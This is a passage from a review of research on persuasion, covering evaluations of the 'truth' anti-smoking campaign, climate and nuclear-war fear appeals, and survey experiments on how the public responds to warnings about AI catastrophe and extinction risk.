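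The evaluators estimated that without the campaign, youth smoking would have fallen from 25.3% to 19.6% between 1999 and 2002. It fell to 18.0%, so by their estimate the campaign accounted for 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, or about 22% of the decline, and other causes accounted for the rest. Those 1.6 points amount to roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers, or a *d* of about 0.06 under the conversion used earlier for quit attempts.

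The method fails if smoking would have fallen faster in the high-exposure markets anyway. Cities tend to have less smoking and stronger opposition to it than rural areas, and they also received more of the advertising. The surveys from before the launch help account for the existing gap, but they can't rule out that it would have widened without the campaign, perhaps because cities were banning smoking in restaurants. In the invented example, a ban that cut smoking by 1.5 points in the second market would produce the same table.

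Joel Moskowitz, a public health researcher at Berkeley, raised a different objection, which Michael Siegel developed in *AJPH Paper on "truth" Campaign Suggests No Effect on Youth Smoking* (2005). If the advertisements worked, smoking should have fallen most in the markets that received the most advertising. When the researchers assumed a straight-line relationship between exposure and smoking, they found no significant effect overall. They found one only after adding the square of exposure to the model, which allows the relationship to curve.

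The resulting curve was U-shaped. At 22,000 points, close to the maximum, the odds of smoking were 0.96 times the odds with no advertising, which is almost no effect. Since the curve also starts at no effect, the greatest benefit must come about halfway, at roughly 11,000 points, or 110 advertisements per teenager. The published graph stopped at 15,000 points and left out most of the return to no effect.

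Part of this may be an artefact of the model. A curve with a squared term can't fall and then stay level, so if the benefit levelled off after 100 advertisements, the fitted curve might still turn upwards. But the high-exposure markets included most of the country's big cities, so the study included many students there, and they showed little sign of a benefit. When the researchers analysed each school year separately, the effect was also statistically significant only for eighth-graders.

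Siegel had himself found some evidence in favour of anti-smoking advertising. He and Lois Biener followed 592 young people in Massachusetts for four years. Those aged 12 or 13 who remembered the state's television advertisements had about half the odds of becoming regular smokers, though older teenagers showed no difference. In *Why American Legacy Foundation Claims About the Impact of Its "Truth" Campaign* (2005), he objected that the foundation had paid for the study of "truth", that its president had co-written it, and that the foundation was using a single study to predict how many lives the campaign would save. He also called the study essentially cross-sectional, which is a little unfair because it included three years of data from before the launch.

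### Following the same teenagers

Four years later, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009) used annual interviews with the same 8,904 young people from 1997, when they were 12 to 17, until 2004. The researchers estimated how the chance of trying a first cigarette varied with the amount of "truth" advertising in each person's television market.

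Each additional 100 advertisements per teenager, or 10,000 rating points, was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke. Among 20-year-olds who had never smoked, for example, 6.8% tried a cigarette, compared with an estimated 8.5% without the campaign. The researchers calculated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people nationwide from trying smoking by the end of 2004.

Exposure still depended on where people lived, so the study has the same weakness as the market comparison. The 450,000 figure also counts people who would have tried a cigarette, and many people who try one never become smokers.

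Random assignment would deal with the problem of location, and the campaign's evaluators tried it. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in seven communities, most of which had received little "truth" advertising. The evaluators randomly chose which of the matched communities would get more, and raised the amount in two of them to at least the national average. Smoking and attitudes did not differ significantly between these communities and the others.

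This is the least favourable result for the campaign, but it is weak evidence that the advertisements had no effect. Awareness of "truth" rose only modestly where the extra advertisements ran, and two treated communities are too few to detect a small change in smoking. The team also found that students who remembered seeing many "truth" advertisements were less likely to start smoking than students who remembered few. However, these groups were not randomly assigned, and only 47% of the original 34,740 students had completed all three surveys.

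Better evidence comes from advertising that the foundation did not fund. Slater reviews a study of state anti-smoking advertisements that compared television markets in a similar way and adjusted for tobacco advertising and other policies. Young people in areas with state advertising had 0.74 times the odds of smoking (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.88). The campaigns used various messages, so the study supports anti-smoking advertising in general more than counter-industry advertising in particular.

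Any effect may also be temporary. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* used data from 2002 to 2017 and found no evidence that students exposed to more of the advertising in their last year of school were less likely to start smoking by 19 or 20. Together, the field studies make it likely that "truth" prevented some smoking, but how much is uncertain, and the effect on each teenager was probably small.

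### An experiment that favoured disease over deception

Field studies compare whole campaigns, but an experiment can compare the messages within them. In *Antismoking advertisements for youths*, Pechmann and Reibling (2006) randomly assigned 1,725 ninth-grade students at eight California schools to watch one of nine videotapes of a television programme with commercial breaks. Eight tapes each included a different type of anti-smoking advertisement, and the ninth had unrelated advertisements for comparison. The students then answered questions about their feelings and whether they intended to smoke.

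Advertisements about young people with serious diseases caused by tobacco reduced the students' intentions to smoke, except among students with conduct disorder, a pattern of persistent aggression and rule-breaking. Neither the counter-industry advertisements nor the tobacco industry's own reduced intentions significantly.

The experiment was too small to detect an effect like the one the field studies report, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict them. With about 190 students per videotape, a true effect of *d* = 0.06 would reach statistical significance only about one time in eleven. The experiment therefore suggests that one showing of a counter-industry advertisement doesn't have a large effect, but it can't rule out an effect from years of such advertising.

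The results might differ for other reasons too. Slater notes that Californians had been seeing attacks on the tobacco industry for years, so the students may have been tired of them. Any experiment like this also tests particular advertisements, and a poor one could make a good strategy look useless. And students watching a videotape in class can't discuss it with their friends over the following weeks, which is how a brand like "truth" is supposed to spread.

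An earlier experiment with 1,667 California students gave a similar result for messages about the industry's marketing. They did no better than the comparison advertisements, though the difference was in the right direction. Messages about the health consequences of smoking did no better either, but those about harm to other people and how to refuse a cigarette reduced intentions to smoke. We should therefore be cautious about concluding from one set of videotapes that messages about disease work better than messages about deception.

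The successful advertisements in Pechmann and Reibling's experiment also turned students against the industry. The researchers had predicted that stories about victims would work more through disgust and anger at the companies than through fear, and students who saw them did report more disgust and anger. Showing people a product's victims may make them angrier at the company than explaining the company's marketing strategy.

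### When the industry runs the campaign

Tobacco companies have run their own programmes to discourage young people from smoking since the 1980s. Philip Morris said its programme was meant "to help reduce underage use of tobacco" (*Consider the Source*), but internal documents show other aims.

In 1984 Minnesota officials proposed the first paid statewide anti-smoking campaign. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, responded by promoting a youth programme, "Helping Youth Decide", to draw attention away from the plan. It planned to send brochures to state legislators and educators, ask for their endorsements and advertise them. *Harmful Marketing* describes a later campaign that supposedly helped parents keep their children from smoking. The industry introduced it in states considering restrictions on tobacco marketing, and used it to persuade politicians that they didn't need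 to act.

The documents also help explain why the advertisements did so little. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* reports that the companies tracked press coverage and their corporate image but never checked whether fewer young people smoked. A public health department has a reason to replace an advertisement it finds useless, but a company that wants goodwill can keep running it for as long as the coverage is good.

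The content of "Think. Don't Smoke" also made it unlikely to work. It left out addiction and long-term health effects, and showed confident teenagers explaining why they didn't smoke. The slogan was an order, which could provoke reactance, and cigarettes might become more attractive to the young when presented as forbidden to them. The Chinese teenagers, who presumably knew little about Philip Morris's record in American courts, also rated its advertisement among the least effective they saw.

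There is stronger evidence that these campaigns were useless than that they made young people more likely to smoke. *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company–Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising on Youth Smoking-Related Beliefs* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) used television ratings from 75 markets to compare areas with more and less of the industry's advertising. *New Study Finds Tobacco Industry “Prevention” Ads Don’t Work* (2006), a press release from the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, summarises the study as finding that the advertisements were ineffective at best and that those aimed at parents encouraged their children to smoke.

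However, the companies chose where to run some of their programmes, and the documents suggest they did so for political reasons. If they advertised more where legislators were worried about a rise in youth smoking, their advertising would be correlated with more smoking even if it had no effect. Davis and colleagues found that students who remembered more of the Philip Morris advertisements were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but not significantly more likely to start.

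### Does the approach work for other industries?

Some people have proposed copying the "truth" campaign for other hazards, including AI, but its effect may have depended on something peculiar to cigarettes. Teenagers could defy the tobacco companies by not buying their product. People can't give up oil or electricity as easily, so learning that a company lied might change what they believe without changing what they do.

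Some evidence on belief comes from research on inoculation, which warns people about a misleading technique before they meet it so that they will recognise it and discount the message. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested this with a mock news article that gave scientists who reject human-caused warming as much space as mainstream climate scientists. Before reading it, some participants learned how the tobacco industry had staged a false debate to confuse the public about scientific agreement. Others read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

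The final sample was 714 Americans, divided among five groups. The table leaves out the group that read both messages, and its last three rows use five-point scales.

| Average answer | No article | Article only | Tobacco tactic, then article | Scientific agreement, then article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among scientists | 68.9% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 86.1% |
| Acceptance of human-caused warming | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.46 | 3.52 |
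| Trust in dissenting scientists | 3.34 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.46 |
| Support for climate policies | 3.55 | 3.50 | 3.53 | 3.70 |

The article lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement by about five points, but learning about the tobacco industry's tactic beforehand prevented this drop. People who knew about the tactic gave estimates about 0.26 standard deviations higher than those who read only the article. The warning worked even though it described a different industry, which suggests that people can apply what they learn from one deception to another.

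Simply stating the 97% figure raised the estimates far more than exposing the tactic did, partly because the question came close to asking people to repeat what they had just read. Combining the two messages gave an average of 83.9%, no better than the figure alone. The one advantage of exposing the tactic, on average, was that it reduced people's trust in the dissenting scientists, which the 97% figure did not do.

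In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues used a message that directly disputed the scientific agreement. It made free-market supporters less accepting of human-caused warming and free-market sceptics more accepting. Explaining the misleading technique beforehand neutralised this effect, so this kind of explanation can help even when the truth is politically unwelcome.

Inoculation may protect people for longer than a single sitting. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research in which it still gave full protection against climate misinformation a week later. But Cook's experiment measured beliefs, trust and policy support, not behaviour, and support for climate policies barely differed between people who had learned about the tobacco tactic and those who had read only the article (3.53 against 3.50). Participants also did not learn what any oil company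 had known about climate change, so the experiment did not test whether anger at such a company would make them more willing to regulate it.

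## Does fear work when no one person can remove the hazard?

A smoker who fears lung cancer can quit, and a householder who fears radon can install a fan. Someone who fears what AI companies may build has no equivalent remedy. She can stop using chatbots, but that protects her very little because the systems may harm her whether or not she uses them. Her other options are political, such as voting, signing a petition or writing to her representative, and these help only if enough other people do the same.

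When no one person can remove the hazard, collective efficacy matters more than self-efficacy. Most people know they could write to a senator, so self-efficacy in the narrow sense is rarely the obstacle. Collective efficacy is harder to come by because people have to guess whether strangers will join in, whether the government will listen, and whether the resulting law will work. Too much confidence can also stop people from acting, since someone who is sure the campaign will succeed without her has no need to write. Smokers don't have this reason to hold back, because they can't protect their own lungs by relying on other people to quit.

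Nuclear war and climate change pose the same difficulty, and researchers have studied how people respond to frightening messages about both.

### Living with the threat of nuclear war

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults, going back to 1945. People expected a nuclear war to be horrific. The share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and in a Chicago survey they put it at one in two.

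Yet the typical person seldom worried about it. About 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, but most did not write to their representatives, sign petitions, or join or give money to campaign groups. Fiske compares them to a friend of hers with cancer, who had a one-in-three chance of dying from it and carried on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was in denial.

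Fiske found no evidence that people expected their actions to make a difference, so they may have done so little because they felt helpless. But she points out that most people do almost nothing political beyond voting, whatever the issue. To show that helplessness about nuclear war kept people from acting, researchers would have to find that they were less active on it than on problems they thought they could solve.

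### What did "The Day After" change?

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on people in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave many viewers feeling hopeless and did not address how to prevent such a war. Whatever his political motives, his complaint matches what Witte's model would predict for a message that presents a severe threat without any information about efficacy. Freeze campaigners tried to supply the missing part by organising viewing parties, public meetings and vigils, one of which drew more than 500 people in Lawrence, Kansas.

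Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, carried out random nationwide telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Other news had little chance to change people's minds between the surveys, but people also had little time to think about what they had seen. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, probably the same survey, which found no change in support for the freeze movement. *Time* magazine reported a poll in which, after the film, support for President Reagan's nuclear policies rose and people thought nuclear war was less likely.

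The film could win few new supporters for a freeze, since as many as eight in ten Americans already supported one in 1982. Viewers could also draw opposite conclusions from the same fear. Freeze supporters saw an argument for stopping the arms race, while Reagan said the horror of nuclear war was why his administration was "doing what we're doing", which included maintaining a strong nuclear deterrent. A film about nuclear war can seem to support any policy meant to prevent one, whereas a high radon reading points to a fairly obvious repair.

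*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports different results from a survey that covered more than policy views. People were questioned at home two weeks before the film and again afterwards. The salience of nuclear war and people's estimates of its likelihood changed substantially. Their feelings about nuclear war became more passive, they rated their chances of survival lower, and they had less desire to survive. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Even so, they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

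The efficacy theories don't predict that people will feel less able to help but more inclined to act. Perhaps the campaigners' meetings and vigils gave people something specific to plan on doing, or perhaps some people felt a duty to act even though they doubted it would help.

Many of the changes appeared in both viewers and non-viewers. Schofield and Pavelchak take this as a sign that the publicity itself had an effect. But arms talks were also at a stalemate that autumn, and the United States was preparing to station new missiles in West Germany, so people might have become gloomier even if there had been no film. The larger rise in intentions among viewers is better evidence that the film itself mattered, although people already inclined to act may have been more likely to watch.

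There is little systematic evidence of what people did after the film. The White House switchboard took a day to count its calls. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and the telephone hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few. Overpeck concludes that the film drew many people into the debate but had little effect on public opinion about a freeze. The film also did not revive the previous year's fears. Surveys cited in a master's thesis by Powell indicate that the sense of imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982.

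Reagan, who had much more power to act than other viewers, saw the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan sped up research on missile defence and still insisted on placing the new missiles in Europe. Both accounts could be right if the change came later. But in early November the Soviet military had also nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a nuclear first strike, so the film's contribution is very hard to judge.

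### Frightening messages about climate change

Climate campaigners have often used fear, partly in the hope of making a slow and distant problem more salient (McQueen 2018). Critics object that it is manipulative and that it discourages people. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole 2009) examined the second objection in two studies of how people respond to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening images were good at attracting attention but generally poor at making people feel personally engaged. People responded better to unthreatening images connected with their everyday concerns. These findings are a reason for campaigners to be careful with frightening images, but an image that doesn't make people feel personally engaged can still help build support for a law.

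A much larger experiment measured several outcomes. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 climate messages or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. One message described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style meant to cause negative emotions.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Average effect of the frightening message |
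|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Ratings from 0 to 100 | A small rise or none (the best message added 2.3 points) |
| Policy support | Ratings from 0 to 100 | A small rise or none (the best message added 2.6 points) |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a climate fact on social media | A rise of 12.1%, the largest of any message |
| Effortful action | Pages completed in a tree-planting task, from 0 to 8 | An apparent fall |

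The averages may obscure a boomerang effect. Among people whose initial belief in climate change ranged from very low to moderate, the frightening message appeared to reduce support for climate policies, even though it made them more willing to share the climate fact. A campaign that judged its advertisements by how often people shared them could therefore choose one that reduced policy support among these people.

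The tree-planting result needs more caution. Participants searched through numbers for particular combinations, and each page they completed paid for a real tree. The messages that appeared to reduce tree planting also took the longest to get through, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent on each message, five of the other messages increased tree planting, though some of the negative effects remained.

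They also suggest that people who had just read about the scale of the problem may have thought a few trees would make no difference. Under the efficacy theories, giving up like this counts as fatalism, but it could also be an accurate judgement about how little private action can achieve. Someone who makes that judgement might still be willing to campaign for a carbon tax, but the experiment did not include a political task to test this.

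### Collective efficacy and political action

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) did include political tasks. It tested 17 messages on 31,324 US residents, who could then write a real letter to their representative, donate money, sign a petition or make various promises. Private and political action can be compared in the control group, which saw no message.

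| Action | Type | Share of the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Flying less | Private, promised | 79% |
| Eating less beef | Private, promised | 71% |
| Supporting climate-friendly politicians | Political, promised | 68% |
| Attending a climate march | Political, promised | 65% |
| Writing to a representative | Political, done | 41% |
| Signing a petition | Political, self-reported | 19% |

People promised political action almost as readily as private action. The gap between what they promised and what they did was larger, so the antinuclear intentions that Schofield and Pavelchak recorded may have led to little action.

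The most consistently successful message combined collective efficacy with the pleasure of taking part. It described how the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group, had helped advance climate policies through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and said that joining in could make readers happier. It raised public advocacy, such as signing up for a newsletter or promising to attend a march, by 10 points on a 100-point scale (*d* = 0.30), and political advocacy by 6 points (*d* = 0.16). Each scale averages several promises and actions, so a 10-point rise does not mean that ten more people in every hundred did something.

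A message that paired a frightening description of storms, droughts and heat waves with possible solutions did less well. But it also emphasized how unfairly the harm would fall on the poor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fear. In follow-up experiments, Goldwert and colleagues found that efficacy and positive emotion each contributed to the successful message, and that the two worked better together than either did alone.

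A different message, which presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life and protecting the environment as patriotic, was the most effective at getting people to write letters. People who read it had 1.27 times the odds of writing to their representative, which would raise the control group's 41% to about 47%. Because that message also contained a threat, the experiment doesn't show that threats put people off political action. Threats may work better when the response is something people are proud to do.

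Encouraging collective action did not seem to discourage private action either. The message about collective efficacy increased promises to fly less and eat less beef about as much as the message that increased them most, which corrected people's ideas of what climate change would cost their households. By contrast, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another large comparison, found that showing people their own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour.

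All these results come from a single sitting. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later, but only 25% replied, too few to show whether the effects lasted. Most of the messages also had little effect on Republicans.

### Scoring two readers of an AI warning

Witte's rule of subtracting threat from efficacy can be adapted to political action by replacing the questions about personal protection. The ratings and the bill in the following example are invented. Two people read versions of an article arguing that a future AI system could escape human control and kill a great many people. The first version ends there. The second adds that Congress is considering a bill to require independent safety tests before a company releases a powerful system, names the committee that will vote on it, and explains how to contact its members.

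| Statement, rated from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) | No action offered | Told of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| This could happen in my lifetime | 4 | 4 |
| It would harm me or my family | 4 | 4 |
| It would kill a great many people | 6 | 6 |
| Nobody could undo the damage | 6 | 6 |
| **Threat total** | **20** | **20** |
| A law requiring safety tests would prevent it | 4 | 5 |
| Congress would pass one if enough people asked | 3 | 5 |
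| Enough people will ask | 2 | 5 |
| I could do my part | 2 | 7 |
| **Efficacy total** | **11** | **22** |
| **Score (efficacy minus threat)** | **−9** | **+2** |

The rule predicts that the first reader will find a way to stop thinking about the article and that the second will write to the committee. Most of the difference comes from collective efficacy. If the extra paragraph had given only contact details, raising just the last rating from 2 to 7, the second reader would have scored −4. He would have known how to write to the committee but considered it pointless.

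Adding the ratings has a flaw here. Someone who gives Congress a 1 and everything else a 7 also has an efficacy total of 22, although a law can't protect anyone unless Congress passes it. Multiplying the ratings, as Rogers originally did with his three beliefs, might suit collective action better.

An experiment could test the prediction by randomly assigning people to read one of four articles, frightening or calm, with or without the information about a real bill. Researchers would record threat and efficacy beliefs, attempts to avoid the subject, and letters actually sent, preferably over several weeks. If the rule is right, the frightening article should produce more letters than the calm one when both mention the bill, and the same number or fewer when neither does. If about 41% of people write letters, as in the climate experiment, the researchers would need about 2,100 people in each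 group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-percentage-point difference between the effect of fear with the bill and its effect without it.

### Is political support cheap enough for fear to be sufficient?

Fear may build political support more easily than the comparison with smoking suggests. Telling a pollster that you support a law takes a few seconds, while quitting smoking takes weeks of discomfort. Signing a petition is also a one-time action, the kind that frightening messages encourage best. People can favour a law without thinking that their own support will make any difference, so a warning that leaves them feeling powerless might still increase support for regulation, even if it would fail to change a habit.

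The nuclear surveys partly support this argument. Most Americans backed a freeze even though they felt they had little influence over the outcome, so policy support does not require much sense of efficacy. But they also seldom worried about nuclear war, so support may not require much fear either.

The climate experiment is less encouraging. The frightening message had a much smaller effect on support for policies than on willingness to share a fact, even though expressing support took no more effort. The policies may explain the difference, because they included higher taxes on fossil fuels, which people would have to pay, whereas sharing a fact would never cost them anything. Safety tests for AI companies would probably have little noticeable cost for most voters, so fear might do more to increase support for AI regulation than it did for carbon taxes.

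The value of such support depends on whether politicians respond to it. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite evidence that public support is the best predictor of whether governments adopt climate policies. But the Reagan administration continued to deploy missiles while about three-quarters of the public favoured a mutual freeze. Goldwert and colleagues cite research in which US policymakers underestimated their constituents' support for clean energy, partly because they heard more often from interest groups and conservatives. Politicians can easily overlook support that people express only to pollsters, and getting people to tell politicians directly takes more effort.

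## What have experiments on AI risk messages found?

Johanna Roniger, a master's student at the University of Oxford, ran an experiment much like the one proposed above for the safety-testing bill. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing, and the others each read a different version of an article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. Roniger took some of her questions from a 2023 opinion poll, and she surveyed people when ChatGPT was still new to the public.

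The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers rated the existential risk from AI a 7, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share who rated the risk a 1 was a third as large as in the group that read nothing. But readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect.

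All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the articles weren't significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

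The most frightening article didn't win the most support for regulation, even though people who felt more fear while reading supported regulation more. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation more likely to work and found the article easier to believe, and Roniger uses these two differences to explain the result. Suppose each point of fear adds 0.1 points of support and each point of confidence in regulation adds 0.2. An article that adds only two points of fear then raises support by 0.2, while an article that adds one point of each raises it by 0.3. The explanation agrees with Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that fear appeals about health are more effective when they tell people that the recommended action works.

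The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less inclined to want one. Perhaps people who have just read about promising safety work see less need to stop. Readers of the fearful and the hopeful articles also had stronger intentions than the control group to look for information about AI risk and to talk about it, but these effects were small, and people may not act on their intentions.

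Roniger calls her own work "highly imperfect", partly because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles might explain the results. She randomly assigned the articles but not the emotions, so someone who already thought AI was dangerous might both feel more fear while reading and want more regulation, even if the fear itself changed nothing.

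### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in April 2025. According to a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of a catastrophe, but participants still worried more about present harms.

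The critics could still be right despite that ranking. Suppose people who see no headlines rate their worry about biased decisions at 80 out of 100 and their worry about extinction at 50. If extinction headlines changed these ratings to 70 and 60, people would still worry more about bias, but the headlines would have distracted them from it. Testing for distraction therefore requires comparing worry about bias between people who saw extinction headlines and people who didn't. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that the warnings do not distract people from immediate harms, and with so many participants they were unlikely to miss a large effect.

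The experiments give good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both extinction from AI and harms such as discrimination by hiring software. However, they can't test whether extinction stories displace other stories in the news or other bills in parliament. A questionnaire can cover every worry, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. A minister who spends a month on a treaty about superhuman AI has a month less for hiring discrimination, whatever the public feels about each.

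### From one sentence to three articles

Experiments have tested warnings of very different lengths. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used a national online survey, conducted before ChatGPT existed, to show some Americans a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Of those who read this warning, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read a sentence about AI's benefits. The three-point difference is small, but the warning was also very short.

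In May 2024 another team randomly assigned a national sample of 3,165 people to read a mock news article about AI's benefits, one about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. The articles, each just over 400 words long, influenced both what people expected of AI and whether they supported its further development. The risk article was about everyday life, including jobs, health care and schools, where it warned that students might no longer learn to write. Because it covered all these subjects at once, the experiment can't show which of them changed people's minds. Its focus on everyday life also means the results are only weak evidence of how people respond to warnings of extinction.

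In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave participants much more to read about AI risk. Between January and May 2026, they gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared the power of AI with that of nuclear weapons. They analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. Their main experiment, with 718 other people, tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it thinks, affects readers' opinions. It made little or no difference, so the choice of verbs probably matters less than the content.

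After reading the Doomsday packet, people judged AI's effect on society to be worse than they had before. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning that their answers were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI systems safe (Bayes factor 37). Their views on whether AI will replace human workers changed little or not at all. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, which is surprising because they had just read three articles about catastrophe.

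The loss of confidence in testing should concern anyone who wants a law that requires safety tests. According to efficacy theories, a warning works best when people believe in the remedy, but this one seems to have made the danger look greater and the remedy weaker. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may have drawn more sceptical answers regardless of the reading. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because they asked the same question both times. For both results, they compared readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers, not with the answers of people who had read neutral articles.

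News about AI can make people wary even when it contains no warning. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 Americans read about recent advances in language, medicine and dating in March and April 2024. One group read about advances in AI and the other about advances in other sciences. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. In language, fear accounted for more of the gap than anything else the researchers measured. Because the two groups read about different discoveries, some of the gap may come from the discoveries themselves. Still, a campaigner who warns about AI probably does not start with a trusting audience.

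### Real news stories, before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of such risks, tested published articles and videos. In its first test, in December 2022, 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 it repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven items, each shown to 50 people.

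| Item | Rise in the average estimate of extinction risk (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0 to 10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote the article that raised readers' estimates most. His plain style may have contributed, but each item had 50 readers, so a few very high answers could have made his article's effect the largest.

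Participants also listed three events that might cause human extinction, before and after seeing the item. About half of those who saw items from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or Yudkowsky either added AI to their list or moved it up, compared with about 30% for Fox News. The Observatory suggests that trust explains the difference, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in the first four outlets and fewer than two-thirds trusted Fox News. This is plausible, but the items also differed in what they said and who appeared in them. Chance could also produce a gap of 48% against 30% between two groups of 50.

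Asking people what might cause extinction is a weak measure of persuasion, because someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI. The tests had no comparison group, and participants could easily guess how their answers were supposed to change. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

The answers people gave before seeing anything are more useful now, as a record of what people thought at the time. In December 2022, 6.9% of participants listed AI as a possible cause of extinction, and in April 2023 12.3% did. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is growth of 78%, since the second figure is 1.78 times the first. Some of the increase might come from the change of sample, because the first test included Dutch participants and the second did not. Either way, most people at the time didn't think of AI when asked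 what could cause human extinction.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about their book at Harvard University. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes discussing objections raised by Greg Kestin of the physics department before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys given to the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

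The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. It would have risen by the same 20 points if the middle respondent had moved only from 59% to 61%. The mean, which is less sensitive to such a step, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience chose the same range both times.

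| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, as we would expect if people were learning new arguments. The experts' fall comes from only two people. Overall, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if moves in either direction were equally likely, so the evening almost certainly affected the answers.

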